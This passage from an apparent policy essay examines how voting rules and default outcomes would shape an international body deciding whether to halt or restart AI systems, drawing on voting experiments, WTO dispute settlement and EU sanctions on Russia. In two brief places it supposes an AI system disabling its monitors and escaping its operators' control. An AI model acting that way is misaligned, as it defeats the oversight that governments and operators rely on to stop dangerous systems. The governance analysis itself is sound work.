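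Bouton and colleagues model majority voting with a veto option. Some members prefer the existing state whatever the facts, and they always use the veto. The others want what is best for the group. They vote much as they would under ordinary majority rule, and use the veto only when one piece of contrary evidence could outweigh a great deal of favourable evidence. Bouton and colleagues show that no member does worse under this system than under unanimity and that some usually do better, so it should be acceptable even to governments that insist on a veto.

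They also find that the veto has an advantage. A government that profits from a running system can block the halt, so it has no need to mislead its colleagues about test results. Under majority rule, it can win only by persuading others, which gives it a reason to lie.

The three-option ballot helps when members are honestly unsure whether to halt a system. In the five-member example, it halts a dangerous system 94% of the time if everyone votes on the evidence and nobody uses the veto. But if one government is determined to keep the system running, the ballot never halts it, and a unanimity rule wouldn't either.

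A drafter can get the same effect by allowing abstentions and requiring a minimum number of yes votes. An abstention then counts against the proposal without blocking it, as in CARICOM. The WTO's consensus rule has no such minimum. In a two-member council, like the one in Scher and colleagues' draft treaty, the third option makes no difference because a majority requires both members.

*Unanimous Rules in the Laboratory* (Bouton, Llorente-Saguer and Malherbe, 2016) tested the idea at the University of Bonn, in 48 sessions with 18 people each. In each of a session's 50 rounds, the computer split the 18 people into two groups of nine. For each group, it secretly chose a blue jar or a red jar and showed each person one ball from it. In the first setting, 70% of the balls matched the colour of their jar. The group then voted, without discussion, on which jar it was. Red was the default, so under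 unanimity a single vote for red made red the group's answer. Everyone in the group earned 100 points if the answer was right and 10 if wrong.

Over the last 25 rounds, groups using unanimity gave the wrong answer 38.3% of the time, compared with 12.7% for groups with the three-option ballot and 12.3% for groups using a simple majority. Nearly all the extra mistakes under unanimity came from sticking with red when the jar was probably blue.

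Under unanimity, participants who saw a red ball blocked 47% of the time, about twice as often as the theory predicts. About 41% of participants always voted blue after seeing a red ball, apparently reasoning strategically, while 31% always blocked. The strategic voters could not offset the blockers because one block was enough to decide the outcome. With the three-option ballot, participants used the veto in less than 2% of their votes.

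In a second setting, 30% of the balls in the red jar were red, compared with only 1% in the blue jar, so a single red ball was enough to make red the better answer. Simple majority rule was wrong 29.3% of the time, because the majority outvoted the one or two people who had seen a red ball. Unanimity was wrong 10.0% of the time and the three-option ballot 13.3%, a difference small enough to be due to chance.

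This second setting resembles a restart vote in which one government has caught the system disabling its monitors. A warning that is almost never false should stop a restart on its own, but a simple majority may ignore it. If warnings are common and often mistaken, letting one member decide discards what the others know. The three-option ballot did reasonably well in both settings, which is useful to a drafter who does not know what kind of evidence the body will have. But the participants all wanted the right answer and could not talk to each other, unlike real governments, which can talk and may want different things.

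### Holding out for a better offer

Some members object to a proposal they would otherwise accept, hoping to get something in return for their consent. James Buchanan and Gordon Tullock argued in 1962 that unanimity encourages this, since the group needs every member's vote. Miller and Vanberg tested the claim in *Decision costs in legislative bargaining* with 48 students at Oxford, who bargained in groups of three over £20. Each time a group failed to agree, the sum shrank by 10%. For half of the students, an agreement needed two of the three votes, and for the other half it needed all three.

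Under majority rule, 87% of first-round proposals passed, compared with 70% under unanimity. Some of that gap exists because three people are less likely to agree than two. But individual students were also more demanding under unanimity. When offered the smallest share they should accept in theory, about 30% of the money, they refused 64% of the time under unanimity and 48% under majority rule. When the offer was more generous, the voting rule made no clear difference.

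Unanimity did protect people. In the last ten of the fifteen periods, more than three-quarters of proposals under majority rule gave one of the three students nothing, while almost every proposal under unanimity gave each student close to a third. Miller and Vanberg think the two findings are connected, because a student who refuses an offer under majority rule risks being left out of the next one, but under unanimity nobody can be left out.

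Later models support this explanation. In Piazolo and Vanberg (2024), *Legislative bargaining with private information*, a proposer makes offers to two other members without knowing how much each would mind if the talks failed. Voting no suggests that a member is hard to please. Under unanimity, the proposer makes that member a better offer in the next round, while under majority rule the proposer turns to the other member, who is easier to satisfy.

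Miettinen and Vanberg (2024), in *Commitment and conflict in unanimity bargaining*, study members who tie their own hands, as a government might by promising its parliament never to accept a restart without compensation. Each promise holds with probability ρ and otherwise turns out to have a loophole. Under unanimity, costly delay is always a possible equilibrium, and it is unavoidable when

ρ < [(*n* − 1) / (2*n* − 1)]^(1/(*n* − 1))

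The reliability threshold is 63% for three members, 82% for five and 97% for 27. When promises are less reliable than that, each member risks a tough demand, hoping the others' promises will fail. Delay is therefore harder to avoid in larger bodies. In this model, any rule that requires less than unanimity removes the problem, because the group can go ahead without a member who asks too much. For a halt body of five, requiring four votes would be enough.

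In these studies, everyone loses something from delay. But in a body that decides whether to halt or resume AI systems, delay can benefit the holdout, because the default continues while the members bargain. If the system keeps running by default, a government that earns money from it and doubts the danger can wait while more worried members raise their offers. It could therefore demand the most for its consent when the others think a halt is most urgent.

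Vetoes do not always lead to deadlock. *Veto games* (Chen and Ordeshook, 1998) analyses a committee whose members take turns proposing changes that anyone can block. If a change would benefit everyone, the first proposer can offer it and the others accept. But once no change can help one member without hurting another, the existing state can last for ever, however unfair it is. A default that keeps an AI system running could last in this way if one government profits from the system and the others have nothing to offer it in return for a halt.

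### When today's decision becomes tomorrow's default

Under a current-state default, the fear of being stuck with today's decision can greatly distort votes when a body votes repeatedly. Dziuda and Loeper illustrate this with two members who both prefer the same alternative on average. Suppose that alternative is keeping an AI system running, and that one member's score for it averages 1 while the other's averages 0.01. Events raise or lower both scores by the same random amount, with a standard deviation of 1, and the members give the next round 95% of the weight they give the present one. Their preferences conflict 34% of the time, but their votes conflict 77% of the time.

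A member that expects future disagreement places more value on the starting point for the next vote, so it defends its preferred state more stubbornly. This makes disagreement more likely and gives the other member a reason to do the same. Small differences in attitude can therefore have large effects. If the second member's average score were 0.1 instead of 0.01, votes would clash about 38% of the time, half as often as at 0.01.

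The less enthusiastic member usually prefers running the system, but it ends up defending the stopped state because it is the one that wants a stop whenever the two members disagree. This could happen even between two governments that are both keen on AI.

The bias disappears under a simple majority because the median member can always reverse a decision later, and so has no reason to fear being stuck with it.

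Dziuda and Loeper also find that a rule favouring one alternative can lead a body to choose that alternative less often than a neutral rule would. Suppose three votes out of five can halt a system but restarting it takes all five. Members who value the system know how hard it would be to restart, so they resist the first halt more strongly. Dziuda and Loeper suggest that this effect could occur in the US Congress, where measures that raise the deficit need 60% of the votes and measures that cut it need a simple majority.

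A fixed fallback removes this incentive but does not always improve the results. If long periods when running is clearly better alternate with long periods when stopping is clearly better, a fixed fallback will be wrong much of the time. In Dziuda and Loeper's example of this kind, the moving default sometimes does better, but only slightly.

Under unanimity, even a mild fear of getting stuck in a halt can greatly reduce the chance of one. Suppose this fear lowers each of five members' chances of voting to halt a dangerous system from 0.8 to 0.7. The chance of a halt would fall from 94% to 84% under majority rule, but it would fall by about half under unanimity, from 33% to 17%.

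## Three defaults at the World Trade Organization

The WTO has 166 members, and on most matters any one of them can block a decision by objecting. If each member independently had a 1% chance of objecting to a proposal, the chance of at least one objection would be 81%. Yet the WTO has adopted hundreds of rulings that the losing government disliked, while one proposal with more than 130 supporters has failed over a hundred times. Much of this difference comes from what happens by default when members disagree.

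| Decision | If members cannot agree | What one member can do alone |
|---|---|---|
| Ruling in a trade dispute, before 1995 | The ruling does not bind the loser | Block the ruling |
| Ruling in a trade dispute, since 1995 | The ruling binds the loser | Save the ruling when all the others want to reject it |
| Appointment of an appeal judge | The seat stays empty | Keep the seat empty |
| Renewal of the ban on digital customs duties | The ban ends on its expiry date | End the ban |

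### When the loser could block a ruling

Before 1995, governments settled trade disputes under the General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade (GATT), a treaty they had applied since 1948. A government that thought another had broken the rules could ask for a panel of neutral officials to judge the complaint. Each step needed consensus, including the consent of the accused government, which could therefore block the appointment of the panel, the adoption of the ruling, and any trade sanctions for ignoring it. A ruling did not bind anyone until the members adopted it, so without consensus the disputed tariff or subsidy stayed in place, which in the terms used for AI is a running default.

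Robert Hudec, a legal scholar who sat on several trade panels, reports in *The New WTO Dispute Settlement Procedure* (1999) that members failed to adopt 12 of the last 29 GATT rulings (1990 to 1995), including six of the final nine. In the 1980s, the procedure resolved more than 80% of disputes, although losing governments had the same veto.

Hudec thinks governments held back from vetoing rulings in the 1980s because each wanted a working system for its own complaints. By the end of 1990 they had agreed on a new procedure without the veto. Blocking a ruling under the old procedure could then no longer damage a system they expected to need, so he calls these late vetoes "free". Governments on a halt body could change their behaviour in the same way. A government that expects to need the other members' consent next year has a reason to use its veto sparingly, but it loses that reason if it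 plans to leave or expects the body to be replaced.

A blocked ruling could still have some effect. Davey (1987), in *Dispute Settlement in Gatt*, describes two American complaints against the European Community, over subsidies for canned fruit and preferences for Mediterranean citrus. The United States won both, but members never adopted the rulings. The two sides settled anyway, 47 and 52 months after the complaints. When members did adopt a report in those years, they took about a year on average from the decision to appoint the panel. The veto often delayed a result without preventing it. A four-year delay is expensive for an exporter of canned fruit, but it could mean complete failure for a halt body trying to stop a dangerous AI system.

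Governments gave up the veto to stop unilateral US trade sanctions, not because they had come to trust each other more. In December 1988 they had considered giving it up and decided to keep it. That same year, the United States had expanded Section 301, a law that called for sanctions against countries it judged to be breaking trade rules, without waiting for GATT. When other governments protested, the United States replied that GATT procedures were too slow and weak, and complained in particular about the veto. The other governments offered to accept a stricter procedure if the United States stopped imposing such sanctions on its own. Within a year of the December 1988 decision, negotiators had agreed on the main elements of the deal.

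Hudec describes this as a choice between two evils. The status quo had become less attractive to the governments that the veto protected, because they could now expect American sanctions if they kept it. Similarly, a government that blocks a halt to AI systems may reconsider if the likely alternative is a rival's cyberattack on its data centres, though negotiating under that threat would be far more dangerous than negotiating over tariffs.

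### Reversed consensus since 1995

The WTO reversed the old rule. Its members, meeting as the Dispute Settlement Body, adopt a panel's ruling unless they all agree to reject it. This is called reversed consensus or, among WTO lawyers, negative consensus. The losing government can block the ruling only if every other member joins its objection.

The same rule applies to setting up a panel, except that an objection can delay it by one meeting. On 22 May 2026, India blocked China's first request for a panel on Indian tariffs and solar incentives. China asked again on 23 June and got its panel, although India still objected to the case, as Kanth's *Trade* (2026) reports. On 24 November, the United States blocked Brazil's first request for a panel on new American duties. If Brazil asks again, the American objection will not be enough to block the panel.

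WTO members have never rejected a ruling under reversed consensus. To do so, they would need the agreement of the government that had just won the case, which has strong reason to refuse. But the winner can agree to a delay. China won a panel report against Türkiye over electric vehicles in July 2026, and the two governments then asked for more time to negotiate. In November the members postponed the report again, until 17 December, according to the WTO's *Brazil requests dispute panel regarding additional duties imposed by the United States* (2026).

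Reversed consensus makes adoption automatic in practice, so whoever writes the ruling effectively makes the decision. At the WTO, that is a panel that has heard both sides. If a halt body used reversed consensus without such a panel, any member could halt a system by proposing a halt and then refusing to join a consensus against it. In the five-member example, letting any one member halt a system stopped a safe system 41% of the time. The WTO's experience supports an automatic halt only where independent evaluators must first find a danger.

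Even a binding ruling doesn't remove a tariff by itself. The losing government has to change its own law, and if it refuses, the winner can seek compensation or permission to retaliate. A halt order would likewise depend on someone being able to switch off the chips.

### How the Appellate Body emptied

The WTO's founders gave governments a right of appeal to persuade them to accept automatic rulings. The Appellate Body has seats for seven judges, who serve four-year terms that members can renew once. Three judges hear each case. The founders kept ordinary consensus for appointments, so one member's objection can keep a seat empty.

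The United States began blocking appointments under President Obama and continued under Presidents Trump and Biden. It did not have to remove any judges. As their terms ended, the number of judges fell from seven to four by the end of 2017 and to three in the autumn of 2018. Two more left in December 2019, and the remaining judge could not hear new appeals alone. The last judge's term ended on 30 November 2020.

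The United States could never have obtained a consensus to abolish the Appellate Body. It got much the same result by blocking appointments to fill vacancies, because each expiring term moved the body closer to the state the United States preferred. A rule that "the court continues unless all members agree to close it" would not have protected the Appellate Body, because it still formally existed.

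Colombia regularly proposes, on behalf of a large group of members, to start choosing new judges. The United States blocked this for the 98th time on 23 June 2026 and for the 100th time in September (Law360, *US Blocks WTO Appellate Body Selection For 100th Time*). The count reached 102 on 24 November, when Colombia spoke for 132 members, counting the European Union as one. The group had 130 members in April 2025. Adding the EU's 27 countries to that figure, Van den Bossche (2025), a former chair of the Appellate Body, found in *In Search of Consensus on WTO Consensus Decision-Making* that 157 of the WTO's 166 members supported the proposal.

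The United States argues that the judges exceeded their powers by creating rights and obligations that governments had never negotiated, and it has listed 56 examples from 2000 to 2019. It also says that refilling the seats before a reform would restore a court with the same faults, and that repeating the proposal achieves nothing. Colombia's group replies that the WTO's rules require members to fill vacancies as they arise, and that the court can work while reform talks continue. Even if the American criticism is right, the veto affects far more than the 56 examples, because it denies every member an appeal on any subject.

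An AI agreement could have the same weakness. If the Director-General's term under Scher and colleagues' draft treaty ended and either government on the council refused every candidate, there might be nobody to order an emergency change to the training limits. That would favour letting systems keep running wherever an official must act to stop them. Where a run needs inspectors' approval before it starts, an empty office would block it, because nobody could give permission.

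### How an appeal to an empty court stops a ruling

The empty seats matter for more than appeals, because they let a losing government escape reversed consensus. It works like this:

1. A panel rules against a government. Members must adopt the report within 60 days unless they all agree to reject it or one of the parties appeals.
2. The losing government appeals, for which it needs nobody's permission.
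3. The members cannot consider the report for adoption until the appeal is over.
4. An appeal needs three judges, and there are none.
5. New judges need consensus, and the United States objects.
6. The appeal therefore never ends, and the ruling never becomes binding.

Trade lawyers call this appealing "into the void". In a routine statement on another dispute, the American delegation noted that members would consider the report under negative consensus "unless either party were to appeal the panel report first" (Office of the United States Trade Representative, *U.S. Statements at the April 21, 2026, DSB Meeting*, 2026). The negative consensus rule still exists, but since 2019 it has bound only governments that choose not to appeal.

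A case about American clean-energy subsidies shows the whole sequence. The Inflation Reduction Act of 2022 gave renewable energy projects extra tax credits if they used enough American steel and components. China complained to the WTO in March 2024, and on 30 January 2026 a panel found that the extra credits broke several trade agreements. *Into the Void* (Naidu, 2026) explains that the United States had not disputed the breaches and relied only on an exception for measures that protect public morals. The panel rejected that defence because officials and senators had promoted the law for economic reasons, such as energy security and domestic manufacturing.

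The panel recommended that the United States withdraw the credits by 1 October 2026, according to ARY News' *WTO panel backs China in case against US clean energy subsidies*. The American trade office responded that WTO rules could not deal with harmful excess capacity in industries such as energy technology. The United States then appealed. Its notice of appeal is dated 24 February, the same day it blocked the appointment of Appellate Body judges for the 95th time (Kanth 2026, *In a twist, US appeals to Appellate Body that it keeps non-functional*). The 1 October deadline passed without the United States being bound to meet it.

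Naidu, who works for the South Centre, an organisation of developing countries, concludes that the quality of a legal defence matters less when a government can keep a measure in place indefinitely by appealing. The case supports that point unusually well, since the United States did not contest the breaches in its defence. Other losing governments can also appeal to the empty court, including those that vote to refill it. In November 2025 the EU and Indonesia each appealed against parts of a ruling on stainless steel.

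An AI agreement could contain a similar gap. Suppose a system has to stop when independent evaluators find a danger, unless all five governments reject the finding. The company's home government can ask a review board to examine the finding first, and the system runs during the review. If that government can also block appointments to the board, it can leave the board empty and keep the system running indefinitely. The article on appointments would then defeat the pause default in the main article. If the system had to stay off during the review, an empty board would keep it off, and a safe system might never restart.

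A member can block an automatic decision through the agenda as well as through appointments. In 2021 Venezuela asked for a panel on American trade restrictions, and reversed consensus should have guaranteed one. But the United States objected to the meeting's agenda, which needs ordinary consensus, so the meeting could not take place. Van den Bossche counts this among the abuses of consensus. A drafter who wants an automatic decision therefore has to make the agenda, the meeting and the appointments automatic too.

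Some governments have repaired the system among themselves. Under the Multi-Party Interim Appeal Arbitration Arrangement, they promise in advance to send appeals to arbitrators instead of the empty court. The original participants included the EU, China, Brazil and Canada, and Japan joined later. Governments outside the arrangement can also agree to arbitrate a single case, as Türkiye did in a dispute with the EU over medicines. *Appeals after the Appellate Body* (Pahis, 2024) reports that the arbitrators issued their award 90 days after Türkiye appealed. But the arrangement cannot bind a government that refuses to take part. Similarly, four governments could promise each other to halt AI systems on their own territory, but the fifth could keep its systems running.

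WTO members are also discussing whether to make panel reports final, an option raised at an information session on 27 October 2026. Without appeals, an appeals court with no judges could no longer block a ruling. But governments would lose the chance to appeal a panel's mistakes, and adopting the reform would itself require consensus.

### Why the members do not vote

The WTO's founding agreement allows a majority vote when members cannot reach consensus. Some trade lawyers have proposed using such a vote in the General Council, where all members meet, to appoint judges. With 132 supporters, the proposal would pass easily. However, the Dispute Settlement Body appoints the judges, and the separate rules on disputes require it to decide by consensus. Supporters of a vote would have to argue that the General Council can step in when the Dispute Settlement Body fails to do its duty. The United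 States would very likely reject both the vote and any ruling by judges appointed through it.

Members have been reluctant to vote even when the law clearly allows it. In a 2025 Trade, Law and Development article on consensus, Robert Wolfe and Peter Ungphakorn write that members were mistaken to hold a vote on admitting Ecuador in 1995, because they already had a consensus and had misread the rules. Wolfe and Ungphakorn find no vote since. In 1999 members refused to vote even though they could not agree on a new director-general, because they feared setting a precedent for larger questions.

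Wolfe and Ungphakorn think voting would destroy the WTO. A government has to defend WTO decisions to its parliament and public, and would struggle to pass a law that other countries had imposed on it. In a 2024 paper, the African Group and the African, Caribbean and Pacific Group called consensus "non-negotiable" because it gives every member an equal say and protects the smallest and poorest from the strongest. At the International Monetary Fund and the World Bank, by comparison, richer countries have more votes. Van den Bossche adds that consensus makes decisions more legitimate.

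The veto protects a weak country when a powerful group wants it to accept a new obligation, but it is harder to justify when a member blocks something that would not bind it. In 2024, 126 members, 90 of them developing countries, asked to add to the WTO's rules an investment agreement that would have bound only those that joined. India refused, partly because it objects to negotiations on new subjects while older promises to developing countries remain unmet. South Africa and Türkiye later joined India's objection. The veto protected some developing countries' bargaining position at the expense of others that wanted the agreement.

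A group including Singapore, Switzerland and The Gambia proposed "responsible consensus", under which members would keep the veto but promise to compromise and to argue from evidence. Türkiye replied that nobody knew how this would work in practice. The United States supported the idea and suggested starting with procedural matters, but in 2025 it was still blocking the procedure for choosing judges. Such a promise offers weak protection if each member decides for itself when its refusal is responsible.

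Consensus can also fail weak countries when they need a decision. Under GATT, a small country that won a case against a large one needed the loser's consent to adopt the ruling. Since 1995 the small country has been able to secure adoption alone, unless the loser appeals to the Appellate Body, which now has no members. A small state in an AI halt body could face the same problem as under GATT. If it has no AI companies but fears a system running abroad, a veto over halting doesn't help it, because it needs a halt and any other member can block one. Under a pause default, it could use its veto to keep the system off.

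### A ban that ended without a vote to end it

In 1998 WTO members agreed not to charge customs duties on electronic transmissions, such as downloaded software and streamed films. Trade officials call this temporary ban the e-commerce moratorium. Ministers renewed it at one conference after another, and each renewal needed consensus. In 2024 they extended it until their next conference or 31 March 2026, whichever came first.

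That conference took place in Yaoundé, Cameroon, from 26 to 30 March 2026. Ministers did not agree to renew the ban, so it lapsed on 30 March, even though it had been in place for almost 28 years.

The American government blames Brazil and Türkiye for blocking the renewal. Others blame the United States for refusing a short extension that would have kept the ban in place. Both can be true, since consensus allows more than one holdout. If some members will accept only a short renewal and another insists on a long one, each side can blame the other's refusal for ending the ban. The American account leaves out that a short extension would have kept the ban Washington wanted for the time being, and the opposing account leaves out that the United States would have faced the same veto again when the extension ran out.

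Because the ban would end by default, a government content to see it end lost nothing by letting the talks fail, while a supporter that held out for a better renewal could lose the ban altogether. The United States kept the Appellate Body empty against 132 members because an empty court was the default, but it could not keep the ban in force when the default was for it to lapse. Its refusal of a short extension may have contributed to that outcome, so the comparison does not fully isolate the effect of the default.

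Suppose five governments have halted an AI model for 90 days and all want the halt to continue. Two will accept only 30 more days, and one insists on a year because it doesn't want to reopen the question every month. Neither extension gets unanimous support, so the model can restart on day 91, although none of the governments wanted it to. When a halt has an expiry date, disagreement about how long to extend it ends the halt, unless the rules provide for the shortest extension on which everyone could agree.

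The end of the customs ban left each government free to introduce duties on digital trade or leave it untaxed. The end of an AI halt could likewise leave each government free to keep its own systems off. But rivals' companies would move ahead of those in a country that did so, which makes voluntary restraint harder to sustain than a common halt.

Talks returned to the WTO's headquarters in Geneva but have not restored the ban. In October 2026 the General Council met for two days without deciding on the ban or wider reforms, according to Law360's *WTO General Council Meeting Concludes Without Decisions*. Trade β Blog's *TIMELINE* (2026) reported in September that members broadly agreed on preserving consensus but disagreed on most details of reform. Now that the ban is gone, its supporters need every member's consent to restore it.

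### Speed, secrecy and lasting harm

Trade disputes move too slowly to be a model for emergencies. Nearly two years passed between China's complaint about the American tax credits and the panel's ruling. Even the arbitrators' 90 days in the Turkish case would be a long time to leave a dangerous AI system running. A halt body could borrow the WTO's automatic adoption of rulings, but it would need a way to stop a system before the full investigation.

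Evidence is also easier to get in trade disputes. China could read the American tax credits in a published law, and the panel could compare the text with the agreements. But an AI company may keep a training run secret, and its government may know more about the system than the other members do. Reversed consensus cannot help if nobody outside has enough information to bring the case. The WTO's record is therefore more useful for understanding what happens once a body has a finding than how it gets one.

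The largest difference between trade disputes and AI halts is how much harm a mistake can do. When a member blocks a trade ruling, exporters lose sales, and governments can still negotiate compensation years later, as they did over canned fruit. Some AI harms might be impossible to repair, such as a system helping to cause a deadly epidemic or escaping its operators' control. A wrongful halt is more like the trade cases because it often means lost income and delayed services, though patients could also die if a hospital depends on the system. The WTO cases show how one holdout could keep a system running or halted for years, but the worst damage from a blocked halt could happen within days.

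## Three defaults in the EU's sanctions on Russia

The WTO's ban on digital customs duties lapsed when its members could not agree to renew it. The European Union's sanctions on Russia also expire unless all 27 member states agree to extend them, but the governments have kept renewing them. The EU first imposed economic sanctions in 2014 over Russia's actions in Ukraine, and greatly expanded them after the full-scale invasion of February 2022. They restrict trade, finance and energy. Under a separate list, the EU freezes the assets of about 3,000 people and organisations and bars those people from travelling to the EU.

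Different parts of the EU's sanctions policy on Russia have different defaults. The member states, the subject and the war are the same for every part, so the default's effect is easier to see.

| Part of the policy | If governments do not decide | What one government can do alone |
|---|---|---|
| New sanctions | No new measure | Block the measure |
| Existing economic sanctions and listings | They end on their expiry date | End them |
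| Frozen central bank assets, since December 2025 | The freeze continues | Neither end the freeze nor save it |

### New sanctions

Any EU government can block a proposed sanction by refusing to agree to it. EU foreign ministers met on 23 February 2026, hoping to adopt their 20th package of sanctions before the fourth anniversary of the invasion the next day, but Hungary blocked it. Hungary said it would keep blocking the package until it received Russian oil again through the Druzhba pipeline, which crosses Ukraine. The flow had stopped on 27 January after what Ukrainian officials called a Russian drone attack, though Prime Minister Viktor Orbán blamed Ukraine without offering evidence. Irish Examiner's *EU fails to pass new sanctions targeting Russia after objection from Hungary* (2026) reports that Hungary also threatened to obstruct a €90 billion loan to Ukraine that it had accepted in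 December. Poland's foreign minister suspected that the real motive was the Hungarian election in April.

Hungary faced no deadline. Each week of deadlock left the existing sanctions as they were, and the block lasted two months. Orbán lost the election on 12 April. On 23 April the oil flowed again and the EU adopted the package, according to S&P Global's *EU to revisit blocked Russia sanctions, prepare 21st package* (2026). Orbán's defeat and the return of the oil came within a fortnight of each other, so it is hard to tell which led Hungary to lift its veto. The February proposal had included a full ban on maritime services for Russian crude oil, but the final package included only a legal basis for a future ban.

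Veto threats continued after Orbán's defeat. Liboreiro and Bertuzzi (2026), in *Chaotic sanctions negotiations expose cracks in EU front versus Russia*, describe how other governments bargained over the 21st package in July. Bulgaria threatened to veto the whole package unless the EU removed the head of the Russian Orthodox Church and the founder of the oil company Lukoil from the proposed blacklist, and the EU removed both. The EU also dropped limits on Russian cod and pollock after Portugal and Germany objected. Austria won a promise to look for a way to offset a bank's €2.1 billion loss in Russia. Liboreiro and Bertuzzi suggest that these governments could previously hide behind Orbán. Vetoes by one outspoken member can therefore mask how many others would use theirs.

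The EU had already agreed unanimously to a full ban on Russian liquefied natural gas. Greece, which has the world's largest merchant fleet, wanted its ships to be able to carry the gas to customers outside the EU after the ban's cut-off date of 1 January 2027. Greece could not change the ban alone, so it withheld its consent to the new sanctions package until the others agreed to an exemption. A state can therefore use its veto over a new measure to weaken one already agreed.

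### Sanctions that lapse unless everyone renews them

The fixed default for existing EU sanctions is that they end unless the governments renew them. Until the summer of 2026, the governments renewed the economic sanctions and the individual listings every six months, on separate dates. In several of these renewals, at least one government held out.

| Renewal | Who held out | What they asked for | What they got |
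|---|---|---|---|
| January 2025, economic sanctions | Hungary | Help after Ukraine stopped carrying Russian gas | A statement from the European Commission about gas and oil pipelines |
| March 2025, listings | Hungary | Nine names off the list | Three of them |
| September 2025, listings | Hungary and Slovakia | Six businessmen off the list | None, but a renewal for six months instead of twelve |
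| March 2026, listings | Slovakia | Alisher Usmanov and Mikhail Fridman off the list | Neither |
| September 2026, listings | France and Luxembourg | Usmanov and Fridman off the list | Both, in return for a renewal of three years |

The sanctions survived all five renewals.

In January 2025, Hungary's reasons changed as the deadline approached. Payne and Bayer reported for Reuters that Orbán first wanted to consult the new Trump administration. After Trump said he was ready to increase economic pressure on Russia, Hungary turned to its complaint about gas. The statement it accepted said that the Commission, the EU's executive, was ready to continue talks with Ukraine and would ask for assurances about oil, but it did not promise any gas.

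In March 2025, Hungary vetoed renewing the listings three times in one week, according to Novaya Gazeta Europe's *EU renews sanctions on Russia after being held to ransom*. It gave way on the Friday, a day before the listings were due to expire. Hungary got Usmanov's sister, a businessman and Russia's sports minister removed from the list. A fourth person was also removed, but TVP World's *EU renews sanctions on Russian individuals and entities* attributes this to the weak legal case against him.

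In September 2025, Hungary and Slovakia failed to get any of the six businessmen off the sanctions list, but they won a concession that may have been worth more than the removal of any one name. Denmark, which then chaired the Council, had proposed renewing the listings for a year at a time to leave fewer openings for vetoes. NAKO's *What is known about the Russian businessmen* describes the six-month renewal as a compromise with Hungary and Slovakia, which could therefore ask for removals again in March.

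In March 2026, Slovakia asked for the removal of Usmanov and Fridman, two of the best-known Russian billionaires on the sanctions list. Ukrainska Pravda's *EU extends personal sanctions over Russian aggression, with some exceptions* (2026) says that the Turkish president, Recep Tayyip Erdoğan, had reportedly asked Slovakia's prime minister to get Usmanov removed. Cyprus had been neutral on Usmanov but changed its position after reports of Erdoğan's letter, according to bne IntelliNews' *Cyprus acts as a “third force” in EU sanctions extension vote*. If Cyprus was ready to refuse a list without Usmanov, its disagreement with Slovakia could have ended the listings. The Council instead renewed about 2,600 listings until 15 September and removed only two others, apart from those of people who had died.

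### Why nobody carried out the threat

A threat to let sanctions lapse is powerful because one government's refusal to renew them would undo so much. In June 2025 a failed renewal would have lifted restrictions on trade, finance, energy and technology together, and released about €210 billion belonging to the Russian central bank. The governments would then have needed unanimity to restore the sanctions, so the holdout could have blocked that too. Conceding three names or a statement about pipelines was minor by comparison.

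Carrying out the threat would also hurt the holdout. It would face 26 governments whose consent it needs for its own projects, and it could no longer trade its consent to a renewal for concessions every six months. Outside support matters too. Orbán did not object to the June 2025 renewal, and De La Feld (2025), in *Orbán pulls out; the EU renews 17 sanctions packages against Russia*, quotes a diplomatic source who said Orbán lacked US backing.

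Both sides therefore have reason to bargain until the last moment and then settle for something small. This works only if everyone judges correctly how far the others will go. Six successful renewals in a row, counting June 2025, are not strong evidence that everyone will always judge correctly. If each renewal had a 10% chance of failing, all six would still succeed 53% of the time.

Putting all the listings in one decision makes the threat harder to carry out. If governments had voted on each name separately, Hungary could have removed all nine people from the list in March 2025 by refusing to renew their listings, without affecting the others. It got only three removed because it had to threaten about 2,400 listings to remove anyone.

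Bundling sanctions into a single large package makes existing ones easier to keep but new ones harder to add. One objection to listing a bishop can hold up new measures against banks and tankers that nobody opposes. Some EU officials would therefore like to adopt new measures one by one, as the EU already does when it blacklists ships that carry Russian oil covertly.

### The firmest supporter had the weakest veto

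The listings came up for renewal again in September 2026. France joined Slovakia in asking for Usmanov's removal, although it was among the governments most committed to pressure on Russia. A French diplomatic source cited "a specific national security issue" and requests from international partners. According to Meduza's *‘A triumph of money, filth, and hypocrisy’* (2026), France received in exchange a pardon for a French citizen convicted in Azerbaijan. Luxembourg then asked for the removal of Fridman, who had brought a $16 billion claim against it.

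On 14 September, a day before the listings were due to expire, ambassadors agreed to extend them by seven days, as The Straits Times' *EU envoys extend Russia sanctions by seven days to debate six-month renewal* (2026) reports. This extension also needed unanimity. It gave the governments time to talk without changing their bargaining positions.

Latvia wanted Usmanov and Fridman to stay on the list, but its veto could not keep them there. If Latvia refused the deal, the whole list would expire at midnight on 22 September, ending the sanctions on both men and about 3,000 others. France also supported the list, but its expiry would at least have ended the sanctions on Usmanov, as France wanted.

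Latvia abstained, which under EU rules does not prevent unanimity. The Brussels Times' *EU members extend Russia sanctions but delist two oligarchs* (2026) reports that Belgium also abstained. Latvia's prime minister said his country would look to impose its own sanctions, according to The Express Tribune's *EU renews Russia sanctions* (2026).

In exchange for the two removals, the EU got a much longer renewal, until 22 September 2029. Supporters of the sanctions could call this a good outcome, since removing two names out of about 3,000 secured the rest for three years. Ukraine's foreign minister called the decision to remove the men "shameful and unjustifiable". Euronews' *'No one's happy'* (2026) reports that officials and diplomats in Brussels feared a dangerous precedent. The next holdout will know that even a firm supporter of Ukraine got a name removed by threatening the whole list.

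### Fewer deadlines

EU leaders had already agreed, on 18 June 2026, to renew the economic sanctions for twelve months instead of six. Pakhnyuk (2026), in *EU leaders agree to 12-month extension of Russia sanctions*, notes that this was the first full-year renewal and that Orbán had repeatedly used the six-monthly talks to press for concessions. The Council put the decision into law, with an expiry date of 31 July 2027.

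Any government could have vetoed the longer term, and Hungary and Slovakia had obtained a shorter one for the listings the previous September. The change came two months after Orbán's election defeat. At the same summit, all 27 leaders endorsed joint conclusions on Ukraine for the first time since March 2025, according to Agence Europe's *At twenty-seven, Europeans decide to extend economic sanctions against Russia* (2026). A member that benefits from frequent deadlines can veto a longer term, so the others may have to wait until no member objects.

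In three years, a six-month cycle has six deadlines (counting the one on the last day), a twelve-month cycle has three, and a three-year term has one. Any of the 27 governments can refuse at each deadline. Suppose each government has a 1% chance of refusing at each deadline, independently of the other governments and of what happened before. The chance of at least one refusal is then 1 − 0.99²⁷, or about 24%, at a single deadline, and 1 − 0.99²⁷ᵏ over *k* deadlines.

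| Length of each renewal | Deadlines in three years | Individual chances to refuse | Chance of at least one refusal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six months | 6 | 162 | 80% |
| Twelve months | 3 | 81 | 56% |
| Three years | 1 | 27 | 24% |

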